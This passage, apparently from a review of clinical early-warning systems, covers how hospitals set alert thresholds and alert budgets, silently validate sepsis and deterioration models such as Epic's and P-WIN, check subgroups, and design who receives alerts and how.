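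NNE has the same weakness as PPV when researchers calculate it by admission. Mehta and colleagues compared P-WIN with the unit's older rule-based tool at thresholds where both caught the same share of emergencies. The older tool's NNE by admission was only about 1.6 times P-WIN's, but the older tool sent three times as many alerts per patient-day.

In *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022) estimated how many staff posts would be needed to respond to alerts. They applied NEWS2 to 100,362 admissions at a large hospital in Birmingham. They defined an event as a death or an unplanned move to intensive care within 24 hours of a score, and excluded patients with a decision against resuscitation. On an average day, 12.3 of every 100 patients reached the urgent-review threshold of 5 at least once. Because those patients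 kept scoring high, alerting on every such score would produce 37.6 alerts per 100 patients a day. Checking only each patient's first score of the day would produce 5.3.

If each response takes a clinician an hour, the hospital would need 7.8 full-time clinicians per 100 beds to answer every alert, 2.6 to see each flagged patient once a day, or 1.1 to respond only to the first scores. The one-hour figure is a rough guess that the study took from a Dutch surgical ward, and a hospital should use its own. But the sevenfold range comes entirely from what counts as an alert, so a team has to decide that before it discusses staffing.

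### Net benefit

Neither PPV nor NNE shows whether a threshold is a good choice, because neither includes what it costs to miss a patient. Net benefit does, by putting true and false alerts on one scale. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, define it as:

Net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

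The weight *w* expresses how bad a false alert is compared with a missed case. To set it, clinicians decide how many patients they would be willing to examine to find one with the condition. If they would examine ten patients to find one with sepsis, they accept nine needless examinations for each useful one, so *w* is 1/9. This means they consider missing a case of sepsis nine times as bad as examining someone needlessly.

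For the 1,000 admissions at the lower threshold, net benefit is 0.056 − 0.140 ÷ 9, or about 0.040. The alerts are as useful as a system that found 40 patients with sepsis and sent no false alerts. Sending no alerts has a net benefit of zero, and examining all 1,000 patients has a negative net benefit because the 930 needless examinations outweigh the 70 useful ones.

The choice between the two thresholds depends on what clinicians will accept.

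| Per 1,000 admissions | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 56 | 42 |
| False alerts | 140 | 47 |
| Net benefit if staff would examine 10 patients to find one | 40 | 37 |
| Net benefit if staff would examine 5 patients to find one | 21 | 30 |

The lower threshold finds 14 more patients but requires 107 more examinations, or nearly eight for each extra patient. Clinicians should choose it if they would accept that many examinations to find one more patient, and otherwise keep the higher threshold. A group that can't agree on a threshold may find it easier to agree on how many examinations it would accept for each extra patient.

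This form of net benefit assumes that staff can examine every patient the model flags. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, correct for this with realized net benefit, which is the net benefit that remains when resources are limited. If staff could reach only 100 of the 196 patients flagged at the lower threshold, in no particular order, they would find about 29 with sepsis, and the net benefit would fall from 40 to about 21. The paper's own example is a model for admission to intensive care when only three beds are free. Converting surgical beds for very high-risk patients recovers some of the lost benefit, but each false positive then subtracts more from it.

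### The alert budget

With an alert budget, the unit first agrees on how many alerts a day staff can handle, and the team then looks for the threshold that catches the most events without exceeding that number. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* takes a similar approach in palliative care, deriving the risk threshold from the share of patients the service wants flagged. In the surgical study of low blood pressure, researchers started with 31 candidate thresholds and the option of no alerts. They discarded any that produced more than a set number of false alerts an hour (0.10, 0.25 or 0.50) and chose the one with the highest sensitivity among the rest. If two thresholds tied, they chose the one that sent fewer alerts. The no-alert option is sensible because a weak model may have no threshold worth using.

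Martin-Loeches and Cai give the example of a 20-bed intensive care unit where a model scores each patient six times a day. If 5% of the 120 daily scores cause an alert, staff get six alerts a day, or about 2,190 a year, and at a PPV of 20% roughly five of the six are false. Staff might accept at most two alerts a day and require at least one in three to call for action. The daily limit would then allow no more than 1.7% of scores to cause an alert, or 0.4% if the model scored patients hourly. Because the percentage depends on how often patients are scored, a budget is best written as alerts per day.

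The second condition can be stricter than the first. The hourly-scored unit described earlier receives 0.4 true alerts and 4.8 false alerts a day. For one alert in three to be true, it could receive only 1.2 alerts a day in total, so false alerts would have to fall to 0.8. Raising the threshold that far would probably lose some true alerts too, so the team may need a refractory period, a better model or staff who will accept a higher share of false alerts.

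Martin-Loeches and Cai stress that their numbers are only illustrative. A reasonable alert budget depends on staffing, existing workload, whether the alert interrupts people, and how much harm a missed event would do. The budget can also be too small, because in Romero-Brufau and colleagues' experience, staff who rarely get an alert don't become familiar with the response.

### Does a budget sacrifice patients?

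An alert budget limits how many events the system can catch, however many patients are getting worse. The Birmingham figures, which use only the first score of each patient's day, show this loss.

| NEWS2 threshold | Alerts per 100 patients a day | Share of events caught | Number needed to evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.2 | 55% | 84 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 46% | 52 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 37% | 34 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 26% | 25 |

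To stay within a limit of three alerts per 100 patients, the hospital would have to raise its threshold to 6. Over the nine months studied, that would have avoided 6,541 alerts but failed to flag 52 more of the 580 deaths and intensive care admissions. When several conditions share one limit, some can end up with no alerts. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated a single limit for nine symptoms, with alarms for no more than 10% of treatments. When the researchers applied the same risk threshold to every symptom, the system sent no alarms for nausea or anxiety, because few patients had a high enough risk of either.

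Defenders of budgets reply that staff time is limited, and extra alerts can use up the time sicker patients need. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, test this in a simulation using sepsis data from eight New York hospitals. A physician assistant looks after sepsis care for 200 patients per shift, and checks 60% of flagged patients and 10% of the others until time runs out. The researchers varied the number of checks possible in a shift from 10 to 100. Flagging a fixed 20% or 40% of patients, whatever the staffing, found up to 40% fewer sepsis cases than the best threshold. Too many flags crowded out the highest-risk patients when time was short. The objection to a tight budget is right when staff have time to spare, because too few flags left that time unused.

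Chan and colleagues also show that a unit shouldn't simply match alerts to capacity. In a smaller example, 100 people have risks spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a service can see ten of them. One in ten would ask to be seen without any alert, so matching alerts to capacity would mean flagging nobody, and the average risk of those seen would be 0.50. Flagging the 30 people at highest risk produces 25 requests for the ten places but raises that average to 0.71.

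These results come from a simulation, and the rates of 60% and 10% are estimates the researchers made with a clinical colleague. Their main version also assumes that the assistant picks at random among the patients who need a check, whereas an assistant who sees the scores would start with the highest. When the researchers allowed for this, their recommended threshold still worked well in most cases. A lower threshold did better when very few checks were available, because the ranking kept low-risk patients from taking up time. The case for a strict budget is therefore strongest for alerts that arrive one by one and need a response, and weaker for a ranked list worked through from the top.

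A hospital can also pay for more staff to handle more alerts. If each alert takes an hour, lowering the Birmingham threshold from 6 to 5 would require about half a full-time post per 100 beds, or 126 hours of a clinician's time for each additional event flagged. Some of the patients in these additional events would have died or gone to intensive care even with the warning, and ward staff would have noticed others without it, so the number of hours per patient helped would be higher.

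## Testing a model on local patients before staff see its alerts

Estimates of a model's alerts are only as accurate as the sensitivity and specificity used to calculate them, and a hospital buying a model usually has figures from other hospitals' patients. Local validation means measuring both again on the hospital's own patients. The most realistic way to do this is silent deployment, in which the model scores patients in real time but only the people running the test can see the results.

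A sound test has six steps, each of which guards against a particular mistake.

1. Choose the outcome. The team writes down what counts as sepsis or deterioration, and how soon after an alert it must occur, before seeing any results. Otherwise it can pick the definition that flatters the model.
2. Fix the threshold in advance, using older records. A threshold chosen after the test will partly fit that period's chance patterns and do worse in the next one.
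3. Run the model on live data with its output hidden. Live data arrive late, incomplete or not at all, which a tidy archive conceals. Hiding the output also keeps staff from reacting to it and changing the outcomes the team is trying to measure.
4. Compare the model with current practice on the same patients. A model can do well and still add nothing to NEWS2 or a nurse's judgement.
5. Check subgroups. A good average can hide poor results in intensive care or in one ethnic group.
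6. Decide by criteria agreed at the start, such as a minimum sensitivity and an alert budget. After months of work, a team will be tempted to launch whatever the results.

### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it before anyone outside the company had tested it thoroughly. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on the records of 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. According to a summary by NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung institute, the model sent alerts for 18% of patients at a threshold of 6 on a scale of 0 to 100, and missed 67% of those with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. Epic's information sheet had given 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Only 12% of the patients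 flagged had sepsis (the PPV by patient), so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Many of those patients were already getting antibiotics. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, or 7% of all sepsis cases. It flagged nearly 7,000 hospitalisations in all, so staff would have examined about 38 patients for each one they might otherwise have missed.

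Epic objected to the threshold, saying that such a low value would suit a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net", while attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The company also complained that the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals must do before launch, and it cited the 183 patients as a point in the model's favour (TechTarget, *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*).

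Epic was right that different users need different thresholds, but the threshold of 6 was within its recommended range of 5 to 8. The model missed 67% of cases at that threshold and would have missed more at a higher one. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUROC, which is calculated without one.

Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Medicare, the federal insurance programme. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing varies between hospitals and clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. A model built on Epic's definition is trained to predict when clinicians will recognize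 sepsis, which is of little use to clinicians who have not recognized it.

Results also varied between hospitals. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later test on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

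### Alerts about patients whom doctors already suspect

Version 1 of the model used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 10:00, the model's score rises at 10:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 11:00. An evaluation would count this as a 45-minute warning, although the doctor had acted before the alert. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the outcome the model is meant to predict.

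Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. They looked for the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which helps doctors judge how severe an infection is. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The researchers calculated the model's performance three times, discarding more of the later scores each time.

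| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV by hospitalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first such order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians had started to act, Epic's model did no better than chance. Leakage is only part of the reason, since any model has less data early in a hospital stay. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no current orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop of 0.09 suggests that the lack of early data explains a good part of the 0.15 drop in Epic's model.

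The strictest test, which cuts off the scores at the first order, may be too strict. That order was a lactate test in nearly half of cases, and a doctor who orders one may still be undecided about treatment, so an alert at that point could speed it up. When the researchers instead cut off the scores at the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was 0.55, which is still poor. A hospital that records when staff place these orders can run the same check on any model. It should also ask the vendor whether the model's inputs include treatments.

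### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began work on a new model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan paper came out, and released it in August 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reports that the company also adopted Sepsis-3, the international definition, which requires a suspected infection and signs of organ damage. Version 2 can also be trained on a hospital's own past patients.

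Wong and colleagues tested the model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had each trained it locally. To compare the sites, they set each one's threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases. The share of visits flagged is calculated here from their other figures.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
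| AUROC by visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits flagged | 19% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| PPV by visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| High scores per true one, sepsis within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| High scores per true one, sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median warning before sepsis, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

The same product would flag nearly one visit in five at Michigan but one in twenty at MetroHealth, a public-service hospital in Cleveland. Hospitals also can't use each other's thresholds. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

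Differences between the hospitals' patients probably explain much of the variation. At Emory and MetroHealth, most sepsis began in the emergency department, and the model seems better at detecting infections that patients caught before arriving. Michigan and Oregon are referral centres with sicker patients who stay longer, and more of their sepsis begins on the wards. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but not the highest PPV, because sepsis was rarest there. Most alerts were false at every site, even with repeats silenced for eight hours.

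Version 2 is still clearly better than version 1, which ran silently on the same patients and had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs by visit of 7% to 14%. Version 2 also depends much less on what doctors have already done. When Wong and colleagues counted only the scores before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90, and the median warning time ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

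However, staff at all four sites were receiving version 2's alerts during the test. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if someone orders a culture and gives antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, it can therefore help the patient meet the definition used to judge whether the alert was correct. This effect was probably small, because Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch from version 1, and staff were already used to that version's alerts. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. A hospital installing its first model can test it silently because staff don't yet depend on one.

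### How the definition of sepsis changes the result

Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, tested version 2 silently, so no clinician saw its scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023, then ran it on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals from March to August 2024. They also read 35 patients' records to check that their computer queries were finding the right cases.

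They judged the same scores against three definitions of sepsis. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, US hospitals report care quality under SEP-1, and the CDC designed the Adult Sepsis Event to track sepsis across the population. The PPVs below are for thresholds that balance missed cases against false alerts.

| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC by visit | PPV by visit | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
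| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 7% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 6% | 1.4 hours |

A vendor could truthfully advertise an AUROC of 0.94 or 0.85 for the same model at the same hospitals, depending on the definition of sepsis. AUROC is highest under SEP-1, but PPV is highest under Sepsis-3, partly because Sepsis-3 counts more than twice as many patients as having sepsis. None of the three definitions is simply correct. Sepsis-3, for example, leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody recognized or treated, although an alert could help these patients most. A hospital should use the definition that fits its reason for buying the model, and report results under at least one other so readers can see how much the choice affects them.

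The choice of patients matters just as much. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency patients who went home, and only 374 of those 135,163 people had sepsis. The model can easily rank such patients below the sick ones, which raises the AUROC. Among emergency patients who were admitted, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The best-balanced threshold was 18 instead of 9, and the model still flagged 36% of them. For individual scores over the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is at high risk. An intensive care unit should therefore ask for results from intensive care.

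Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's check. Discarding scores after the first blood culture or antibiotic order made no difference under Sepsis-3, but discarding those after the first lactate test lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. They conclude that performance did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result. But their measure of precision rose as the AUROC fell, so a change in the mix of patients may explain part of the drop.

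### P-WIN's 90 days of silence

The clearest recent example of the whole procedure comes from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where Tweedy and colleagues ran P-WIN silently in a paediatric intensive care unit of about 100 beds from 7 January to 7 April 2026. They had defined an event as cardiopulmonary resuscitation, connection to a machine that takes over from the heart and lungs, an emergency dose of dilute adrenaline, or an unplanned breathing tube. An alert counted as true if an event followed 1 to 24 hours later, because a warning of less than an hour leaves little time to act. They set the alert threshold using records from 2021 and 2022, in which it had caught 80% of events, and suppressed repeat alerts for 12 hours.

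The 1,005 patients had 363 events. Tweedy and colleagues excluded events in the first hour after admission, because no alert could have predicted them in time, and any within 24 hours of an earlier one. That left 99 events in 62 patients. They compared P-WIN with the unit's existing rule-based tool and with its staff huddles, short meetings at 8 am and 8 pm where clinicians name the patients most likely to get worse during the next shift.

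| | P-WIN | Rule-based tool | Staff huddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events caught | 73% | 39% | 23% |
| Alerts per patient-day | 0.21 | 0.12 | not given |
| PPV by admission | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| PPV by alert | 4% | 3% | 10% |

P-WIN caught somewhat less than the 80% of events expected from the older records, which is common when a model is tested on new patients. With only 99 events, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 81%. A smaller unit with 25 events in the same time would have an uncertainty of about 17 percentage points either way, so it should run its test for longer.

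P-WIN still caught more events than the older tool (61% versus 39%) when the researchers raised its threshold until both sent the same number of alerts, so the extra alerts it sent at the lower threshold do not fully explain its higher detection rate. The alert rate is an average of each admission's own rate, which means a child who stays two days counts as much as one who stays two months. A unit with many long-stay patients should therefore also count its total alerts per day.

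P-WIN's PPV is 12% when counted by admission and 4%, or one true alert in 25, when counted by alert. Both figures are correct, and they differ because of repeat alerts. About 300 admissions had at least one alert, and in 36 of them (12%) an alert came 1 to 24 hours before the patient's first event. A patient who is at high risk for three days might set off an alert every 12 hours until an event occurs. Only the last two of those six alerts fall within 24 hours of the event, so this patient counts as one success by admission but as two successes and four failures by alert. A patient who stays at high risk for ten days without an event counts as one failure by admission and about twenty by alert.

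When staff named a patient at a huddle, they were right 10% of the time, two and a half times as often as P-WIN's alerts, but they named so few patients that they missed 77% of events. The 10% may understate their judgement, because they were looking for a wider range of dangers than the study counted, such as the risky removal of a breathing tube. Staff could also act on their concerns, and if they prevented an event, the study would have recorded a false alarm. This couldn't happen with P-WIN's alerts because nobody could act on them. A fairer comparison would raise P-WIN's threshold until it flagged as few patients as the huddles did.

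The results favour using P-WIN alongside existing methods, because staff or the older tool caught a few events that it missed, including two cardiac arrests. P-WIN was weakest soon after admission. The events it missed came a median of 25 hours after the patient arrived, compared with 151 hours for those it caught.

The silent run also tested the computing system. A round of scoring typically took about eight minutes, but 18 rounds took longer than the half-hour between scores. When some requests for data failed, the system had to reuse the patient's last stored values. Tweedy and colleagues want these failures fixed before any clinician relies on P-WIN. They also found that a version with 12 inputs instead of 550 caught 69% of events. The difference from the full version could be due to chance, so a hospital with limited computing capacity might start with the smaller one.

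Testing a model silently raises an ethical problem because it withholds alerts that might help patients. P-WIN flagged eight of the ten patients who needed resuscitation, but their doctors and nurses did not see the alerts. Withholding them could be defended because nobody could be sure beforehand that they would be useful, 24 in 25 were false, and the existing tool and huddles continued as usual. This defence weakens as evidence accumulates, so the team should set an end date before the trial begins.

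### Six scores on the same patients

A hospital that has not yet chosen a model can test several at once. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues compared six on 362,926 ward admissions at seven hospitals of the Yale New Haven system between 2019 and 2023. Three were commercial models (eCART, the Epic Deterioration Index and the Rothman Index). The others were free points-based scores: NEWS, its successor NEWS2 and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). In 4.6% of admissions, the patient died on the ward or moved to intensive care.

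To make the comparison fair, the researchers chose two thresholds for each score to match NEWS. At the lower threshold, every score detected about as many events as a NEWS of 5, except MEWS, which detected somewhat fewer. At the higher threshold, every score had about the same specificity as a NEWS of 7.

| Score | AUROC | PPV by score, lower threshold | Admissions flagged, lower threshold | PPV by score, higher threshold | Median warning, higher threshold |
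|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 17% | 20% | 23% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 9% | 30% | 16% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 10% | 32% | 19% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 7% | 21% | 17% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 6% | 33% | 15% | 1 hour |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 8% | 36% | 17% | 5 hours |

At the lower threshold, eCART flagged 41,540 fewer admissions than NEWS and missed only 66 more of the 16,693 that ended in deterioration. The Epic index did worse than a score that a nurse can add up on paper. The researchers recorded a warning time of zero hours for any event that a score missed. The Rothman Index missed more than half of the events at the higher threshold, so its median warning time was zero, however early its correct warnings came.

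Two of the researchers hold patents on eCART, and one of them owns part of the company that sells it. The design may also have helped eCART, because the researchers calculated its scores and those of NEWS afterwards from stored records, while the Epic and Rothman scores ran live, with the usual delays. Staff could see those live scores, and if they acted on one and prevented a death or a transfer, the researchers would have counted the alert as false. Edelson and colleagues reply that the results were similar at hospitals with and without mobile alerts. But they also cite studies at Michigan and Vanderbilt in which the Epic index appeared to beat NEWS, under different definitions of deterioration.

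Yale's ranking therefore doesn't settle which product another hospital should buy, but other hospitals can copy the method. NEWS is free, and any hospital that records vital signs can calculate it, so a buyer can require a commercial model to beat NEWS on the hospital's own patients before paying for it.

### Checking subgroups and deciding

P-WIN caught 83% of events in white patients and 57% in Black patients. Tweedy and colleagues describe the model as fair across demographic groups because the difference was not statistically significant. If P-WIN worked equally well for both groups, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and the usual cut-off is 5%. But only 15 Black patients had an event, so the true figure for that group could lie between 33% and 81%. The result is compatible with either no difference between the groups or a very serious one. The test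 would need about 45 events in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real gap of that size. The researchers call for more testing over a longer period, and a hospital in this position should require it before launch.

The larger sepsis studies are somewhat more reassuring. Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients. An AUROC doesn't show how many people with sepsis in each group the model would miss at the hospital's chosen threshold, so a team should also compare sensitivity. The definition of sepsis can also hide unfairness. If doctors tend to overlook sepsis in one group, the patients they never treated don't count as cases under Sepsis-3, so missing them doesn't lower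 the model's measured performance.

After these checks, the team can launch the model, change it and repeat the test, or reject it. Tweedy and colleagues think a PPV of 4% by alert may be too low for alerts that interrupt people. They are looking at other thresholds, and at sending notifications only for the highest risks while showing moderate risks on a display or at the huddle. At Mass General Brigham, version 2 had a positive net benefit only for clinicians willing to examine many patients to find one with sepsis. Its PPV by visit did not exceed 50% at any threshold, so a unit that would examine no more than two patients for each case should leave it off.

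## Designing the alert and choosing who receives it

Once a model passes its local tests, the hospital has to decide how the number it produces will reach someone who will act on it. Randomised trials offer little guidance. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, reviewed 28 of them and found that no one approach was clearly best among fixed rules, predictive models and continuous monitoring. They suspect that results depend partly on whether a system sends alerts to clinicians or leaves them on a screen, and on whether someone is assigned to respond. They could not compare those designs directly, so hospitals have to rely mostly on smaller studies and on other hospitals' accounts of their own systems.

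### Pop-up, display, worklist or page

A pop-up stops the user until they respond, so it is hard to miss. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026) describes one for outpatients with sinusitis, which first ran silently and then appeared on clinicians' screens. The share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%. The advice fits the task because anyone treating sinusitis is already thinking about a prescription, whereas a sepsis pop-up often appears when a doctor has opened the chart for some other reason.

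Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, including 15 clinicians who receive the hospital's pop-up alerts. The clinicians accepted alerts that blocked their work if the danger was serious, but they rarely found the sepsis alerts accurate or informative. Few of the roughly 444 clinicians invited agreed to be interviewed, and those who did may have been more annoyed by alerts than their colleagues. However, *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* also reports that many trainee doctors find sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful. Khan and Schnipper cite a large health system where inpatient pop-ups appeared 53,106 times a month and took about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or about five seconds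 each, which leaves little time to reconsider a diagnosis.

A passive display, such as a coloured score beside the patient's name, doesn't interrupt staff, but it only helps if they look at it. A ranked worklist suits a team that reviews patients in turn, because it puts those at highest risk first. The team may still lack the time to act on every patient listed. When Duke University's health system in North Carolina listed patients likely to be readmitted, staff could intervene for only about a quarter of the flagged discharges, according to Amusa and colleagues.

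A page reaches someone who is away from a computer, and the hospital knows whom it contacted. Dziadzko, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems*, tried to compare pagers, notifications in the record and smartphones in a Florida intensive care unit. Clinicians took a median of 102 minutes to acknowledge a pager alert and 169 minutes for one in the record, but with only 48 alerts the difference could easily be due to chance. None of the 22 alerts meant for smartphones reached them, probably because the app wasn't running, and the system sent them to pagers instead. The phones had worked in a pilot, so a hospital should test delivery during ordinary shifts and keep a backup delivery method.

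The alert's format depends on how soon someone must act. A page interrupts staff, which is justified if a patient needs a visit within minutes. A worklist is enough for a review later in the shift.

### Tiers, repeats and silencing rules

Duke has tried several versions of these rules in two systems. Duke University Hospital launched Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018 to predict sepsis up to four hours ahead. A second model, launched in May 2025, predicts deterioration over the next 12 hours in patients on step-down units, who are too ill for an ordinary ward but not ill enough for intensive care.

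A single threshold is easy to teach because every alert calls for the same response, but tiers let staff monitor moderate risks without being interrupted for each one. Sepsis Watch shows each patient as a coloured card: black if the patient already meets the sepsis criteria, and red, orange or yellow for high, medium or low risk. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes the original rules, under which only black and red cards required a phone call to a doctor. If two tiers call for the same response, separating them only gives staff more to read. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, Duke Regional Hospital plans three levels for the deterioration model, with thresholds that account for how many patients its nurses can handle.

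The deterioration system at first held back repeat pages about a patient for four hours. Duke lengthened this to six after working with the nurses who receive the pages. The main hospital's system now sends 8.7 pages a day, compared with an average of about 12 a day since launch (3,966 pages in total by mid-April 2026). The volume seems to have fallen, though Duke doesn't give separate figures for before and after the change.

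By contrast, the designers of Sepsis Watch chose to keep every patient visible. They dropped an early version's 12-hour "snooze", which removed a patient from the screen, as Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) explain in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. A system can still hold back a page while keeping the patient on the list.

Duke's deterioration system also leaves out patients on comfort care, whose treatment aims only to relieve symptoms. A do-not-resuscitate order does not justify silencing alerts, since a patient who has one may still want antibiotics or intensive care.

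Deciding when to silence alerts about patients already under treatment is harder. A Duke emergency physician complained that ordering blood cultures reliably brought a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. The hospital then stopped requiring a call if the doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment. But starting treatment doesn't guarantee that the patient gets all of it. In the six months of records that Sendak and colleagues used as a baseline, 90% of patients who developed sepsis in the department had blood cultures within three hours, but only 62% had antibiotics. So at least 28% had a culture but no antibiotic by then, and silencing alerts after a culture would have silenced them for these patients. Sepsis Watch instead moves treated patients to a separate list, where the nurse can see which steps remain.

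### What the message should contain

Duke's deterioration page gives the patient's record number and bed, the level of risk, the 12-hour prediction window and the time of the calculation. The nurse can find the patient but has to open the record to learn what is wrong. Duke plans to add flags for the clinical patterns the patient has recently shown.

The time of the calculation can also mislead, because a score calculated at 06:52 may depend on a blood pressure measured at 03:00. A more useful message would list the latest abnormal measurements with their times, name any important missing result, and state what the recipient should do and by when. It should also avoid false certainty. The Florida alerts described sepsis as "detected", although the software could only identify suspected cases.

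Clinicians who receive alerts want to know the reasons for them, although experiments suggest that showing explanations with a score may not improve decisions. Duke's doctors sometimes asked the nurse on the phone why a patient who looked well was at high risk, and the nurse couldn't answer because Sepsis Watch doesn't show the reasons for its scores. If an alert includes measurements with their dates, both of them at least have something to check. Some of the Boston clinicians also preferred alerts that open the relevant order. That saves time when the right action is clear, but a ready-made antibiotic order could encourage a doctor to treat doubtful sepsis without examining the patient.

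### Choosing the recipient

| Recipient | Cost in attention | Delay added | Who answers for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside nurse | Interrupts the care of other patients | Little before the first check, then the time it takes to reach a doctor | The nurse, unless the record shows that a doctor was told |
| Treating doctor | Interrupts someone responsible for many patients | None if the doctor is free, possibly hours if not | The doctor, if the system can show that the alert arrived |
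| Remote nurse | Spares the ward most false alerts but needs a staffed post | A chart review and a phone call | The remote nurse before the call, the ward after it |
| Rapid response team | Takes critical-care staff from other work | The journey to the ward | The team, until it hands the patient back |

Bedside nurses can examine the patient soonest, but their response seems to depend heavily on the number of alerts. Nurses at two Duke hospitals mostly ignored NEWS alerts. Amusa and colleagues report 175,357 of these alerts in a year, with more than 100 a day for some patients. In San Diego, COMPOSER sent each nurse about 1.65 alerts a month, and nurses answered nearly all of them promptly. The two systems also differed in design and accuracy, so alert volume may not fully explain the difference in response.

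A hospital can ask the nurse to do a short check before involving a doctor. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes this arrangement in a children's intensive care unit. Nurses completed checks for 503 of 895 automated alerts, and in only 40 of these were they concerned enough to call colleagues to the bedside. The checks spared doctors hundreds of probably false alerts. But the other 392 alerts had no completed check, and the counts don't show whether anyone looked at those patients.

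Alerting the treating doctor directly saves a step, because the doctor can order treatment, but this helps only if the alert reaches them in time. If a hospital alerts both the doctor and the nurse, each may leave the response to the other. SCREEN, a randomised trial at five Saudi hospitals, dealt with this by giving them different tasks. According to its *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, a pop-up appeared in the patient's record and an alert went to the charge nurse's hand-held device. The nurse was to notify the doctor, who was to assess the patient. Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports that fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when the alerts were active. The wards also received training and feedback, so the result can't be credited to the choice of recipients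 alone.

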